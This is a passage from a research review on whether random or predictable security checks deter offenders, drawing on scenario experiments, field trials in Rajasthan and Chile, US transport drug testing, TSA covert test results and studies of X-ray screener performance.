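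Passengers were no happier with checks that vary by assessed risk. In an online study from ETH Zurich, *The perceived costs and benefits that drive the acceptability of risk-based security* (2022), people associated such checks with less security and fairness. Their views on security, fairness and comfort seemed to affect acceptance more than personal characteristics such as confidence in security staff.

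Random checks appeal to passengers mainly because they are convenient, but at some airports they could save little waiting time. In the official UK statistics *Air passenger experience of security screening*, 63% of the passengers surveyed in 2025 had queued for five minutes or less, and 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with screening.

### Ordinary adults and determined offenders

Some of Bearth and colleagues' participants had trouble imagining that they would smuggle anything, and some found the idea offensive, so the researchers think they may have overestimated deterrence. Participants who were more willing to break small rules, such as by keeping extra change in a restaurant, thought smuggling was more likely to succeed (a correlation of 0.17) and felt less deterred (−0.11). These correlations are weak, and the three questions about rule-breaking did not reliably measure a single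 trait. Still, real smugglers are presumably more willing to break rules than the participants were, so they may be less deterred.

Smuggling gangs can also learn more about a checkpoint than the participants, who had only a paragraph or a web page to go on. A gang can use test runs to tell a checkpoint that screens 30% of people from one that screens 90%, a difference that participants in the first Zurich experiments seemed to ignore. The results probably apply better to first-time smugglers and impulsive rule-breakers, who often know as little about the checkpoint as the participants did.

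It is also hard to predict decisions from these ratings. In the threshold model, a higher perceived chance of success changes the decisions only of people whose threshold lies between the old chance and the new one. None of these experiments measured thresholds, and their participants had nothing to lose. Stotz and colleagues point out that a traveller with a forbidden pocket knife risks only losing the knife, while someone with an illegal object risks punishment, so the same check may deter them differently.

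The Zurich experiments support caution about replacing a universal check with a random one. Participants consistently expected a better chance of getting through the random check, and the people most likely to try smuggling may expect the same. The experiments are weak evidence against adding random checks, because they hardly tested doing so.

### Does uncertainty itself deter?

The Zurich results seem to contradict a common argument for random checks, that people fear what they cannot predict. The argument goes back to a puzzle that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Suppose you win $50 if you draw a red ball from an urn and lose $40 if you draw a blue one. Most people would rather draw from an urn with 50 balls of each colour than from one with an unknown mix, even when every mix is equally likely, so that both urns pay $5 on average. Economists call this dislike of unknown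 odds ambiguity aversion.

Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, in *Any-Where Any-Time*, argues that police could exploit ambiguity aversion to reduce crime without hiring more officers. If offenders dislike unknown odds, vague odds of being caught would deter them more than the same odds stated plainly. This would be a reason for checkpoints to hide the screening rate as well as who will be picked.

Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, explain why vagueness about the chance of being caught could either deter or encourage offenders. Suppose a driver speeds whenever he thinks the chance of a ticket is below 30%. If his best guess is 20% but he thinks it could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, a quarter of that range is above 30%, and he may slow down. If his best guess is 40% and the range is 20% to 60%, a quarter of it is below 30%, and he may take the risk. Vagueness then deters people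 who think the risk is low and encourages people who think it is high. A driver who averaged the possibilities would not be affected by the vagueness.

Barnum and Nagin showed 1,147 American drivers videos of a car doing 76, 82 or 86 miles an hour on a road with a limit of 70. Drivers estimated the chance of a ticket, how sure they were of that estimate, and the chance that they would drive that fast themselves. For each step on a six-point scale from "very sure" to "very unsure", the stated chance of speeding fell by 2.5 percentage points. It fell by about as much when drivers thought a ticket was nine percentage points likelier.

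The effect came mainly from drivers who put the chance of a ticket at 18% or less. Each step of uncertainty made a difference of 3.4 points for them, but only about 0.9 points for everyone else, which is close to nothing. Barnum and Nagin describe this as a reversal, but in their estimates the effect shrinks without changing sign. They also measured drivers' uncertainty rather than randomly assigning it, so other features of the driving conditions may explain part of the result.

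If attackers reacted the same way, secrecy would help most where checks are weak or rare. If 30% of passengers are checked at random and each check has a 50% chance of finding a weapon, an attacker has a 15% risk of being caught, which is in the range where vagueness deterred drivers. If each check has a 90% chance, the risk is 27%, and vagueness would add little.

Other evidence on low and high risks is mixed. According to Barnum and Nagin, a laboratory study by Casey and Scholz found that people cheated less on their taxes when a 10% risk of getting caught was vague, and more when a 90% risk was vague. They also report that Pickett, Loughran and Bushway (2016), in a survey experiment with 878 people on the risk of arrest, found that a higher perceived risk deterred people but vagueness about the risk did not.

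Salmon and Shniderman (2019), in *Ambiguity in criminal punishment*, compared known and ambiguous chances of punishment in a game about paying tax. Players responded to changes in a known chance much as standard theory predicts, but hardly responded to changes in an ambiguous one. Salmon and Shniderman found "at best weak evidence" of ambiguity aversion and doubted that enforcers could exploit it. Their result suggests that a venue that keeps its screening rate vague may gain little deterrence by raising the rate and lose little by cutting it.

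Hiding the rate can make deterrence more expensive. In *Ambiguity and enforcement*, students played police officers and drivers. The officer divided monitoring between two roads, and the driver sped on one of them or not at all. The driver always knew the total amount of monitoring, but the officer could hide how it was split. Hiding the split discouraged speeding when there was little monitoring and encouraged it when there was a lot, so an officer who wanted to prevent speeding had to pay for more monitoring if he hid the split. Officers chose to reveal it about 70% of the time. In an earlier speeding game, by contrast, players sped less when they did not know which of two equally costly combinations of fine and detection risk applied.

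Few of these studies involved offenders. Barnum and Nagin cite one exception, an analysis of young offenders in the Pathways to Desistance study. It found that ambiguity deterred offending when perceived risk was low and had the opposite effect when it was high. *The Impact of Ambiguity-induced Error in Offender Decision-making* also studied offenders, in a field study of people under criminal-justice supervision. It concludes that lax programme design had unintended drawbacks for them and for the authorities. Supervision programmes can repeatedly test the same people, who may then learn how strict the testing really is.

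## Field experiments on random and predictable enforcement

In field trials, researchers observe people who actually break the law and risk a fine, whereas participants in the scenario experiments only imagined breaking it. Two large trials, in India and Chile, compared predictable and unpredictable enforcement. Other studies varied the share of people or projects that officials checked.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

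*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that police in the Indian state of Rajasthan ran in 2010 and 2011. Of the 223 police stations in the trial, 147 set up roadside checkpoints to catch drunk drivers. The other 76 carried on as before, with almost no enforcement. Surveyors saw a checkpoint on only seven of the 925 nights they spent observing roads near those 76 stations.

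Each police chief ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers, and the researchers then randomly assigned stations to different strategies. In 75 stations, police were to hold every checkpoint at the best place, on the best day of the week. In the other 72, they moved among the three places on random days, following a rota the researchers had drawn up in advance. The researchers separately randomized whether a station held one, two or three checkpoints a week. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 pm, for between one and three months.

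Officers stopped about 106 vehicles at each checkpoint, 13% of those passing, and breathalysed drivers who seemed drunk. They caught about two drunk drivers a night. Those drivers temporarily lost their vehicles and usually paid a fine of 2,000 rupees, about $50.

Across all 147 stations, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25%, counting both the campaign and the 90 days after it. In their abstract, Banerjee and colleagues credit these falls to the rotating checkpoints, but in the body of the paper they are the average for rotating and fixed checkpoints together. For rotating checkpoints alone, the paper reports falls of 35% in accidents and 36% in deaths where ordinary station officers ran the checkpoints. The falls are about 30% and 32% if we include the stations where teams from the district reserve force ran them instead.

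At fixed checkpoints run by ordinary officers, night accidents fell by 8% and night deaths by 22%, but neither fall was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths (p = 0.49). The trial is therefore good evidence that rotating checkpoints prevented more accidents than fixed ones, but weak evidence that they saved more lives.

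Rotating the checkpoints made them less predictable, but it also meant that the police covered three roads instead of one. Checkpoints on all three roads with a published timetable would also have left drunk drivers fewer places to go. No station tried this, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of surprise from the benefit of covering more roads.

### How the drivers responded

Police at fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers the more often they checked. Each extra checkpoint per week reduced the number caught by about 0.5 drivers a night, compared with an average of 1.3 across all checkpoints. The number also fell by about 0.1 drivers a night with each week of the campaign, a decline that did not occur at rotating checkpoints. Rotating checkpoints caught about 10% more drivers per night than fixed ones, although the police chiefs had ranked two of the three rotating locations as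 worse. The 10% difference may be due to chance, but the difference in trends probably is not.

Police caught fewer drunk drivers at the fixed checkpoints over time, but accidents nearby hardly fell. Banerjee and colleagues therefore conclude that many drunk drivers had changed roads rather than stopped drinking.

The researchers checked this by asking every station to hold one last checkpoint at its second-best place in the week after the campaign, though only about 60% did. Police in the control stations caught an average of 1.95 drunk drivers. Police at stations where checkpoints had rotated caught 63% fewer. Police at the fixed stations caught 32% fewer, whereas they should have caught more than the control stations if drivers had moved to the second road. The 32% fall could be due to chance, and a calculation that allows for the time since the last checkpoint suggests that it wore off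 after about 39 days.

Banerjee and colleagues explain the puzzle with a model in which each driver chooses every night between the three roads and staying at home. Economists call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and learns each machine's odds only by playing it. A driver who meets a checkpoint learns that a campaign has begun and raises his estimate of the risk on that road. According to the model's estimates, drivers at first expected a checkpoint on 14.5% of campaign nights on the best road, 11.9% on the second and 6.2% on the third.

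Those beliefs would explain why checks on the first road also kept drunk drivers off the second. People assumed that a campaign on one main road would reach the other. They were less afraid of checks on the third road, tried it, met no police and kept using it. This last step is an inference from the model, because the police at fixed stations held no checkpoints on the third road and so did not count drunk drivers there.

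Some drivers may have travelled earlier to avoid the checkpoints. Daytime accidents rose at the rotating stations by about half as much as night accidents fell, though the rise is small enough to be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues found no sign that accidents or drunk drivers had moved into the areas of neighbouring stations.

With two rotating checkpoints a week, about a third fewer cars and motorcycles passed on the main road. Only 2% to 3% of drivers were drunk, so sober people were avoiding the police too. Some of them may have had no licence, and others may have wanted to avoid delay or harassment.

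### The policy the model recommends

Using the model, Banerjee and colleagues then found that the best way for a station to use 20 checkpoints within 120 days depends on what drivers already believe.

| What drivers know | Best length of campaign | Share of checkpoints on the main road | Fall in drink-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drivers in Rajasthan believed, no announcement | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
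| The same, but police announce the start | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| The true length and spread of campaigns, no announcement | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| The same, but police announce the start | more than 22 days | anything from 5% to 95% | 100% |

Drivers in Rajasthan expected a campaign to end within days and to skip the third road, so the police had to continue for months on all three roads to change that expectation. Drivers who already know how campaigns work need only learn that one has started, and most of them learn this quickly from a short burst of checkpoints on the busiest road. Even then, the police should hold 10% of checkpoints on the other roads, because drivers would otherwise switch to those roads at once. This is close to the announced crackdowns that Eeckhout and colleagues recommend, with a high rate of checks in one place and a low rate everywhere else.

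The bottom rows are simulations of drivers the trial never observed, and a 100% fall is not a realistic forecast. The police held only 63% of the checkpoints that surveyors went to see. When Banerjee and colleagues allowed for missed checkpoints, the best plan for Rajasthan hardly changed, but the predicted fall in drink-driving was only 25%.

### Fish inspections in Chile

Chile bans catching or selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish breeds. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) tested ways to enforce the ban in street markets, where vendors travel in groups called circuits. A circuit might set up in one neighbourhood on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays.

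The trial took place in September 2015 and covered all 106 circuits in five central regions, excluding the city of Santiago. Government inspectors visited 83 circuits. They kept to a fixed schedule in 39, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine, and in the other 44 the researchers changed the day at random from week to week. The researchers also randomly assigned the visited circuits to one or two visits a week. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

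To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent surveyors who posed as customers and asked for hake even when none was on display. The surveyors made about 900 visits and did not know which markets the inspectors were targeting.

Hake sales fell during the ban even where nobody inspected. Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls selling hake by a further 19 percentage points. Predictable inspections cut it by an estimated six points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.036).

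Unpredictable visits cost about 10% more than predictable ones because inspectors had to be on call for longer. But Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimate that the unpredictable visits saved three times as many fish, at $4.51 per fish instead of $13.11. Letters, flyers and posters asking consumers to respect the ban cost $4.98 per fish saved. The government later expanded this consumer campaign instead of the inspections, because vendors could not evade the campaign by hiding their stock.

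### How the vendors evaded inspection

A vendor who sees inspectors only at the Tuesday market can sell hake at the Sunday one. In the second half of the month, vendors inspected on several different weekdays cut their sales by nine points more than vendors always inspected on the same day in the same market. The same vendor also sold more hake at markets that inspectors had not visited than at markets they had. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because inspectors chose which of a circuit's markets to visit partly for convenience.

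Vendors also learned ways to sell hake without being fined when inspectors visited. Some kept it in a cooler behind the price board and brought it out on request. Others laid it on ice and claimed that they had frozen it in August, before the ban. The law forbade selling frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. Many vendors told the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were no less likely than others to sell it.

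These tricks were rare at the start of the month, but by the end nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits hid it or passed it off as frozen, and after a fourth inspection almost all did. The shoppers found neither trick in uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected circuit. In uninspected markets closer than that, 4% of vendors used one, apparently because they had heard about the inspections.

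If the shoppers had counted only fresh hake on display, inspections would have seemed to cut sales by 18 percentage points. When they also counted hidden and frozen fish, the fall was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. An agency that measures success by what its inspectors find would have missed this difference.

Hake sales did not move to other circuits. Where vendors knew someone in an inspected circuit, bought from the same fishing villages or worked within ten kilometres of it, sales were if anything slightly lower than elsewhere. The measured displacement came from vendors shifting sales between their own markets and weekdays.

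### When targeting one market works better

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove that a predictable policy can still be better in the long run if inspectors have too little capacity. Suppose a vendor gains 1 from selling hake on a given day and pays a fine of 18 if caught. He will sell openly unless the chance of an inspection is above 1/18, or 5.6%. Now suppose he learns to hide the fish, which costs him 0.1 a day and works in 70% of inspections. He then gains 0.9 and is fined in only 30% of inspections, so he will keep selling until the chance of an inspection reaches 0.9/(18 × 0.3), or 16.7%, which is three times the rate needed to deter him before.

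If a 20% chance of inspection stops a seller in a market but a 10% chance does not, the best way to divide visits between his two markets depends on how many visits inspectors can make. With a total probability of 40%, they should give each market 20%, which stops him in both. With only 20% to share out, an equal split gives each market 10% and stops him in neither. Putting all 20% into one market stops him there, but he sells freely in the other.

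This is the argument for announced crackdowns, applied to markets instead of people. The fish trial does not test this argument, because the trial lasted only a month and vendors were still learning.

### Changing how much officials check

Both trials also varied how often officials checked. In Chile, one visit a week cut sales by 16 points and two visits by seven. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak say the extra visits backfired because vendors who met inspectors more often learned faster how to fool them. The pattern over the month fits that account, since the two groups had similar results at first and diverged later. But the nine-point difference could well be chance (p = 0.28). The result is compatible with two visits being anywhere from about seven points better to 26 points worse than one, so it shows only that doubling the visits brought no clear gain.

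In Rajasthan, three rotating checkpoints a week cut night accidents by 46%, two by 31% and one by 30%. One checkpoint a week thus achieved about two thirds of the reduction that three did. This comparison is uncertain because the estimate for one a week is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and police assigned three a week carried out a smaller share of their assigned checkpoints. Deaths did not follow the same pattern as accidents.

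Unlike those two trials, *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested full coverage, on road-building projects in Indonesian villages. The trial covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Officials could pocket money by overstating what a road had cost, so Olken had engineers independently estimate each road's true cost. Raising the share of projects that government auditors checked from 4% to 100% cut the share of money missing by eight percentage points. The working-paper version adds that the government announced the higher rate beforehand and that the savings more than paid for the audits.

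The audits worked even though every village could foresee them. The trial had no group with an audit rate between 4% and 100%, so it did not measure the effect of rates in between. If the benefit grew in proportion to the audit rate, auditing 30% of projects would have saved about 2.2 points, a little over a quarter of the total saving. If officials responded only above some threshold rate, as in the stadium example with the bottles, auditing 30% could have brought almost all of the benefit or almost none.

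### Random drug tests for transport workers

Random drug testing in American transport is the closest anyone has come to varying the rate of random checks on people. From 1988 the government required employers to randomly test workers in safety-sensitive jobs. After a first year at lower rates, employers had to carry out at least one test a year for every two workers. Because employers drew names afresh each time, about six in ten workers would go a whole year without a random test at a 50% rate, and nearly eight in ten at 25%.

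In 1991 the railways asked to try a lower rate of random drug testing. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Test Program to Evaluate Random Drug Testing Rate* (1994) describes how the regulator let four railways test at 25% while four others stayed at 50%. Each group had three large freight companies and one commuter line. Because workers are picked at random, the share of positive tests estimates how many workers use drugs, just as a random recheck of cleared vehicles estimates how many smugglers got through.

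The Department of Transportation's *Random Drug Testing Program* (1994) gives the results.

| Period | Positive tests, railways testing at 50% | Positive tests, railways testing at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.1% | 0.89% |
| Year to June 1992 | 0.90% | 0.87% |
| Year to June 1993 | 0.80% | 0.94% |
| Third year | 0.77% | 0.86% |
| Three years together | 0.82% | 0.89% |

Over three years the two groups differed by 0.07 points, which could easily be chance and suggests that halving the rate barely weakened deterrence. But drug use fell by about a quarter in the railways that kept the 50% rate and did not fall in the others, which suggests that the higher rate deterred more. Those railways had started with more drug use, though, and so had more room to improve. With eight companies, and no sign that the regulator assigned them to the groups at random, the experiment cannot show whether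 halving the rate weakened deterrence.

Detection fell much more than deterrence did. Halving the testing rate nearly halved the number of drug users found, as the proportional rule predicts, while the number of workers using drugs changed little if at all. In a workforce of 10,000, an annual testing rate of 50% with 0.82% of tests positive finds about 41 drug users, and a rate of 25% with 0.89% positive finds about 22.

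Other comparisons point the same way but are weaker. The Department of Transportation halved the testing rate for its own staff during 1992, and positive tests went from 0.21% in 1991 to 0.25% in 1993, which was not a significant difference. In a survey of haulage companies, 1.20% of tests were positive at companies testing at 50% and 1.31% at those testing at 25%, but the companies had chosen different rates for unknown reasons. Positive rates can also change a lot for other reasons. The Coast Guard's rose from 0.41% in 1991 to 0.78% in 1992, although it tested at about 85% in both years.

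From 1995 the department allowed an industry to cut its random testing rate from 50% to 25% after two years with fewer than 1% positive, and required it to return to 50% after any year at 1% or more. It picked 1% because military and workplace programmes had never reached zero, whatever their testing rate. There was always a "hard-core" group of under 1% whom testing did not deter, because they were addicted or thought they could escape detection. The airlines wanted a rate of 10%, but the department refused, partly because so few tests would catch few users and could take a long time to reveal a rise in drug use. The railway regulator also turned down a second experiment at 10%, so there is no comparable evidence for rates that low.

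Safety+Health's *FMCSA increases percentage rate for random drug testing of CMV drivers* reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, cut the random drug testing rate for truck drivers from 50% to 25% for 2016. NGWA's *FMCSA increases random drug testing rate for 2020* (2020), a trade association notice, reports that the share of positive tests then rose from 0.7% in 2016 to 0.8% in 2017 and 1% in 2018. The agency returned the rate to 50% for 2020, at an estimated extra cost to the industry of $50 million to $70 million a year.

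The lower rate may have gradually weakened deterrence, but no comparable group of drivers stayed at 50%, so drug use might have risen anyway. The rule also has regulators raise the rate after drug use rises, so high testing rates will tend to follow bad years, and a simple comparison could make testing look useless or even harmful. In 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) still used both rates, 25% for train crews and track workers and 50% for mechanics.

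### From roads and markets to a checkpoint

In Rajasthan and Chile, the researchers randomised where and when officials appeared, not which people they checked. Police in Rajasthan chose which vehicles to stop. The trials are therefore most relevant to a venue with several gates, or an airport that moves a team with explosives detectors between terminals, and less relevant to a single gate that everyone has to pass. If a stadium always puts its thorough check at the north gate, regular visitors can learn to use the south gate, much as drivers learned to use another road.

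The Rutgers team told security directors that a predictable partial check has very little value. The table compares random and predictable enforcement, and its Rajasthan figures are for checkpoints that ordinary officers ran.

| Outcome | Predictable | Unpredictable | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night accidents, Rajasthan | −8% | −35% | about a quarter |
| Stalls selling hake, Chile | −6 points | −19 points | about a third |
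| Night deaths, Rajasthan | −22% | −36% | about 60% |

These shares are rough, because the margins of error around the figures for predictable enforcement range from no effect to a sizeable one. They support the direction of the claim, but only in settings where people could easily avoid a check.

The drunk drivers and fish vendors in these trials were ordinary offenders who learned mainly by running into the police. Banerjee and colleagues found no sign that news of a checkpoint spread from driver to driver within three days. But when four American states offered random roadside drug tests, the Department of Transportation suspected that truck drivers were warning each other by radio and avoiding the sites. Organised attackers can also make test runs, so predictable checks should lose their value faster against them than they did in these trials.

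Random checks may also have a smaller deterrent effect on such a group. With two rotating checkpoints a week, each road in Rajasthan had one on about one night in ten, and officers stopped 13% of passing vehicles. A drunk driver who was as likely to be stopped as anyone else faced a risk of roughly 1% per evening trip on that road, but accidents still fell by about a third. Drivers were apparently much more afraid of the police than those odds and a $50 fine would justify. That may be because breath tests were new to them, and the trial gives no evidence that a terrorist or a professional smuggler would react the same way.

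None of these studies compared checking a random 30% of people with checking everyone. Coverage rose from almost nothing to 100% in Olken's trial and fell from a half to a quarter on the railways. A stadium could make this comparison for alcohol by searching every visitor at some matches and a random 30% at others, then rechecking a random sample inside to estimate how many bottles got in. This would not work for bombs, because attempts are too rare to count.

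## Whether checking fewer people makes each check better

The proportional rule assumes that each check is equally effective whether staff check 30% of people or everyone. Staff might do better when they check fewer people, because they would have more time for each one and be less tired. If the improvement were large enough, a venue could check only a sample and still detect as much.

### The break-even rate

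Suppose a quick check finds a weapon with probability q and a thorough one finds it with probability p. Giving everyone the quick check stops a share q of attempts. Giving a random fraction f the thorough check, and everyone else nothing, stops f × p. These are equal when

f = q / p

If a quick check of everyone finds 40% of weapons and a thorough check would find 80%, staff have to check half of all people thoroughly to find as many. If they check only a random 30%, they find 24% of weapons instead of 40%. Even with a perfect check, a random 30% can't match a quick check of everyone that finds more than 30% of weapons.

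To break even without extra staff time, the thorough check must also take no more than p/q times as long as the quick one, or twice as long in this example. The stadium that Kantor and Roberts describe does not meet this condition, because its ten-second check finds 1.27 times as many weapons as the six-second check but takes 1.67 times as long.

A quick check can have a reasonable average detection rate even if it never finds one kind of weapon. Suppose a metal detector finds 80% of guns and no plastic explosive, while a hand search finds 80% of both. If half of attackers bring guns and half bring explosives, putting everyone through the detector stops 40% of attempts, and so does hand searching a random half of people. But attackers who know the detector misses explosives will all bring them. The detector then stops none of the attempts, while the random hand searches still stop 40%.

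Random checks at the break-even rate deter an attacker who knows the odds as much as checking everyone does. But the Swiss volunteers in the scenario experiments preferred to smuggle through the airport with random checks even when both airports had the same detection rate. A venue that wants to keep its deterrent effect may therefore need to check more people than the formula requires.

### Full coverage without full detection

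The case for replacing a universal check is strongest where that check misses most of what it is meant to find, and some tests suggest that checks at US airports did. *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015) cites a June 2015 ABC News report that undercover agents had got fake weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That is a detection rate of about 4%, though with so few tests the true rate could have been anywhere from 1% to 12%.

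The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, ran the tests. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that he told Congress TSA's own covert tests had given similar results. In September 2015, The Washington Times reported that he had tested eight airports and blamed the failures on technology, procedures and human error.

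Screeners did somewhat better two years later. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reports that the reporters asked a source who knew the classified results whether the failure rate was 80%, and were told that they were "in the ballpark". That would mean a detection rate of around 20%, the rate Martonosi and Barnett had assumed for primary screening.

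The 2017 figure appears to be the latest the public has seen. TSA had the results of its covert tests removed from the public version of GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 audit. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the inspector general sent undercover testers to airports again and issued a classified report in November 2025. The report described serious vulnerabilities and doubts about whether scanners could detect threats hidden in shoes, which passengers could keep on starting that year.

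DHS and TSA called the inspector general's warning misleading and cited more than 1,000 tests of their own, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. The number of tests does not show how many the screeners passed. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), the aviation professor Jeffrey Price warns against judging today's checkpoints by old findings, because equipment and procedures have changed, and asks for more recent tests.

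If checking everyone finds 20% of weapons and a thorough search would find 80%, thoroughly searching a random 25% of people would find as many weapons as the existing check. If the existing check finds only 4%, the rate in 2015, searching 5% would be enough. Searching 30% would find more weapons in either case. But the 80% is an assumption, and the same staff would do the searching. If they missed weapons because of poor procedures and human error, a thorough search might find much less than 80%.

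The covert tests also provide little evidence about ordinary passengers. TSA officers find thousands of prohibited items a year, many presumably carried by people who forgot about them or hid them badly. Checking a random 30% of passengers instead of everyone would let about 70% of those items through, even if it caught more professional smugglers.

### When there is almost nothing to find

Screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which searchers missed more targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, searchers looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that it was harmless. They also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they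 required stronger evidence before reporting a target.

The same thing happens to professionals. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed newly trained airport screeners X-rays of five sets of bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth, which had many. The screeners found a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

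Threats at a real checkpoint are much rarer than in any of these experiments. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items. Detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. Players are not trained screeners, so the trend is more informative than their hit rates.

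Staff tend to get worse at spotting threats when threats are rare, and random selection does not make threats more common among the people checked. If one visitor in a million carries a bomb, so does about one in a million of the people picked at random. Selecting people by assessed risk can make threats more common among those checked, as it did for US Customs officers. A check that deters attackers well makes threats even rarer, so staff will probably become worse at spotting the few that remain.

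Many airports use threat image projection to make threats appear more often in X-ray images. The system adds pictures of weapons to the images of randomly chosen real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. At one European airport, about one image in 45 contained a fake threat. That is still only about 2%, a rate that laboratory researchers treat as low.

Checking fewer bags could help here. Staff at that airport had to rescreen every bag with a fake threat, which took time. A checkpoint that X-rayed only 30% of bags could show its screeners fake threats three times as often with the same amount of rescreening. None of these researchers tested whether that would improve detection.

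### Tired and hurried screeners

European rules let a screener inspect X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time, then require a 10-minute break or a different task. The limit seems to come from research on people watching for simple signals, whose attention often declines after about 15 minutes. Studies of X-ray screening have found smaller declines.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer sessions at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to inspect cabin bags for up to 60 minutes or for the usual 20. They analysed only screeners who completed at least eight sessions, 22 in the 60-minute group and 19 in the 20-minute group. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. Together they inspected 436,512 images, and the researchers measured how many of the projected threats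 they found.

The long-session group worked for 35 minutes on average and found 85.5% of the fake threats, compared with 85.7% for the control group. Within long sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners were handling many images a minute, as they were for about 15% of images. Screeners in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired, so the result may not apply to fixed hour-long shifts. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes.

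An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found a larger effect. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At lower loads it stayed stable.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found only small effects. It analysed two years of data from 1,482 screeners at a European airport, covering 642,035 images with fake threats. Screeners missed 13.1% of the threats when they worked beside the passenger lanes and 1.1 percentage points fewer in a quiet remote room. Detection fell slightly with time and with workload. Increasing the workload by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, lowered the hit rate by an estimated 0.2 percentage points.

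Differences between screeners mattered far more than workload. The same estimates imply that a screener one standard deviation below average finds about 80% of the fake threats and one equally far above average finds about 92%. A venue that checks a sample needs fewer screeners, so it could use only its best ones, which would improve detection more than the lighter workload would.

These hit rates are far above the 4% and 20% from the covert tests because they measure something narrower. Projected threats appear only in bags, and they test only whether screeners recognise a picture, often of a kind they have seen before. Covert testers try to get past the whole checkpoint, including the body scanners, the procedures and the staff who search people.

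### Stricter decisions

Screeners can also find more prohibited items by raising the alarm more readily. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, gave 31 certified airport screeners 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. The screeners judged half the images as they would at work, and for the other half they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless.

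Ten of the 31 barely changed their behaviour, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The table gives the results for the other 21.

| | Normal decisions | Stricter decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Items known from training that they found | 79% | 90% |
| Unfamiliar items that they found | 58% | 71% |
| Harmless bags that they rejected | 9% | 25% |
| Average time to clear a harmless bag | 6.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |

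The screeners did not get better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Sterchi and colleagues tracked their eyes and found that they looked at the hidden item about as often under both instructions. Under the stricter one, they were more willing to call it suspicious, so they detected more hidden items but also raised nearly three times as many false alarms. At an airport, each false alarm would lead to a further search.

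Detection would get worse if screeners judged a sample of bags strictly instead of judging every bag normally. In the time it takes to clear 100 harmless bags normally, screeners can clear about 61 strictly. They would find 55% of familiar items instead of 79%, and send 15 harmless bags for a further search instead of 9.

Using the stricter rule as an extra check improves detection. If screeners applied it to a random 30% of bags and judged the rest normally, they would find about 82% of familiar items and 62% of unfamiliar ones. False alarms would rise from 9% to about 14%. These rates may be too high for a real airport, because half the bags in the experiment contained something to find.

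The next table applies the break-even rule to the improvements in these studies. It shows the smallest share of people that staff could check and still match full coverage, if checking fewer people produced the whole improvement.

| Improvement | Detection before | Detection after | Share that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room instead of the passenger lane | 86.9% | 88.1% | 99% |
| Better screener (one standard deviation above average) | 87% | 92% | 95% |
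| Fresh instead of 30 minutes into a busy session | 87% | 94% | 93% |
| Stricter decisions, familiar items | 79% | 90% | 88% |
| Stricter decisions, unfamiliar items | 58% | 71% | 82% |

None of these gains is nearly large enough to justify checking only 30% of people. Checking so few people can match checking everyone only if staff switch to a method that is more than three times as likely to find a weapon, such as a hand search in place of a metal detector that cannot detect the weapon.

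### What random selection asks of staff

None of the screener studies varied the share of people checked, so the effect of random selection on the quality of each check has to be inferred. Checking fewer people should help screeners a little at busy times. It probably does not make them bored and inattentive either, since Buser and colleagues found that detection fell during busy periods but not during slow ones.

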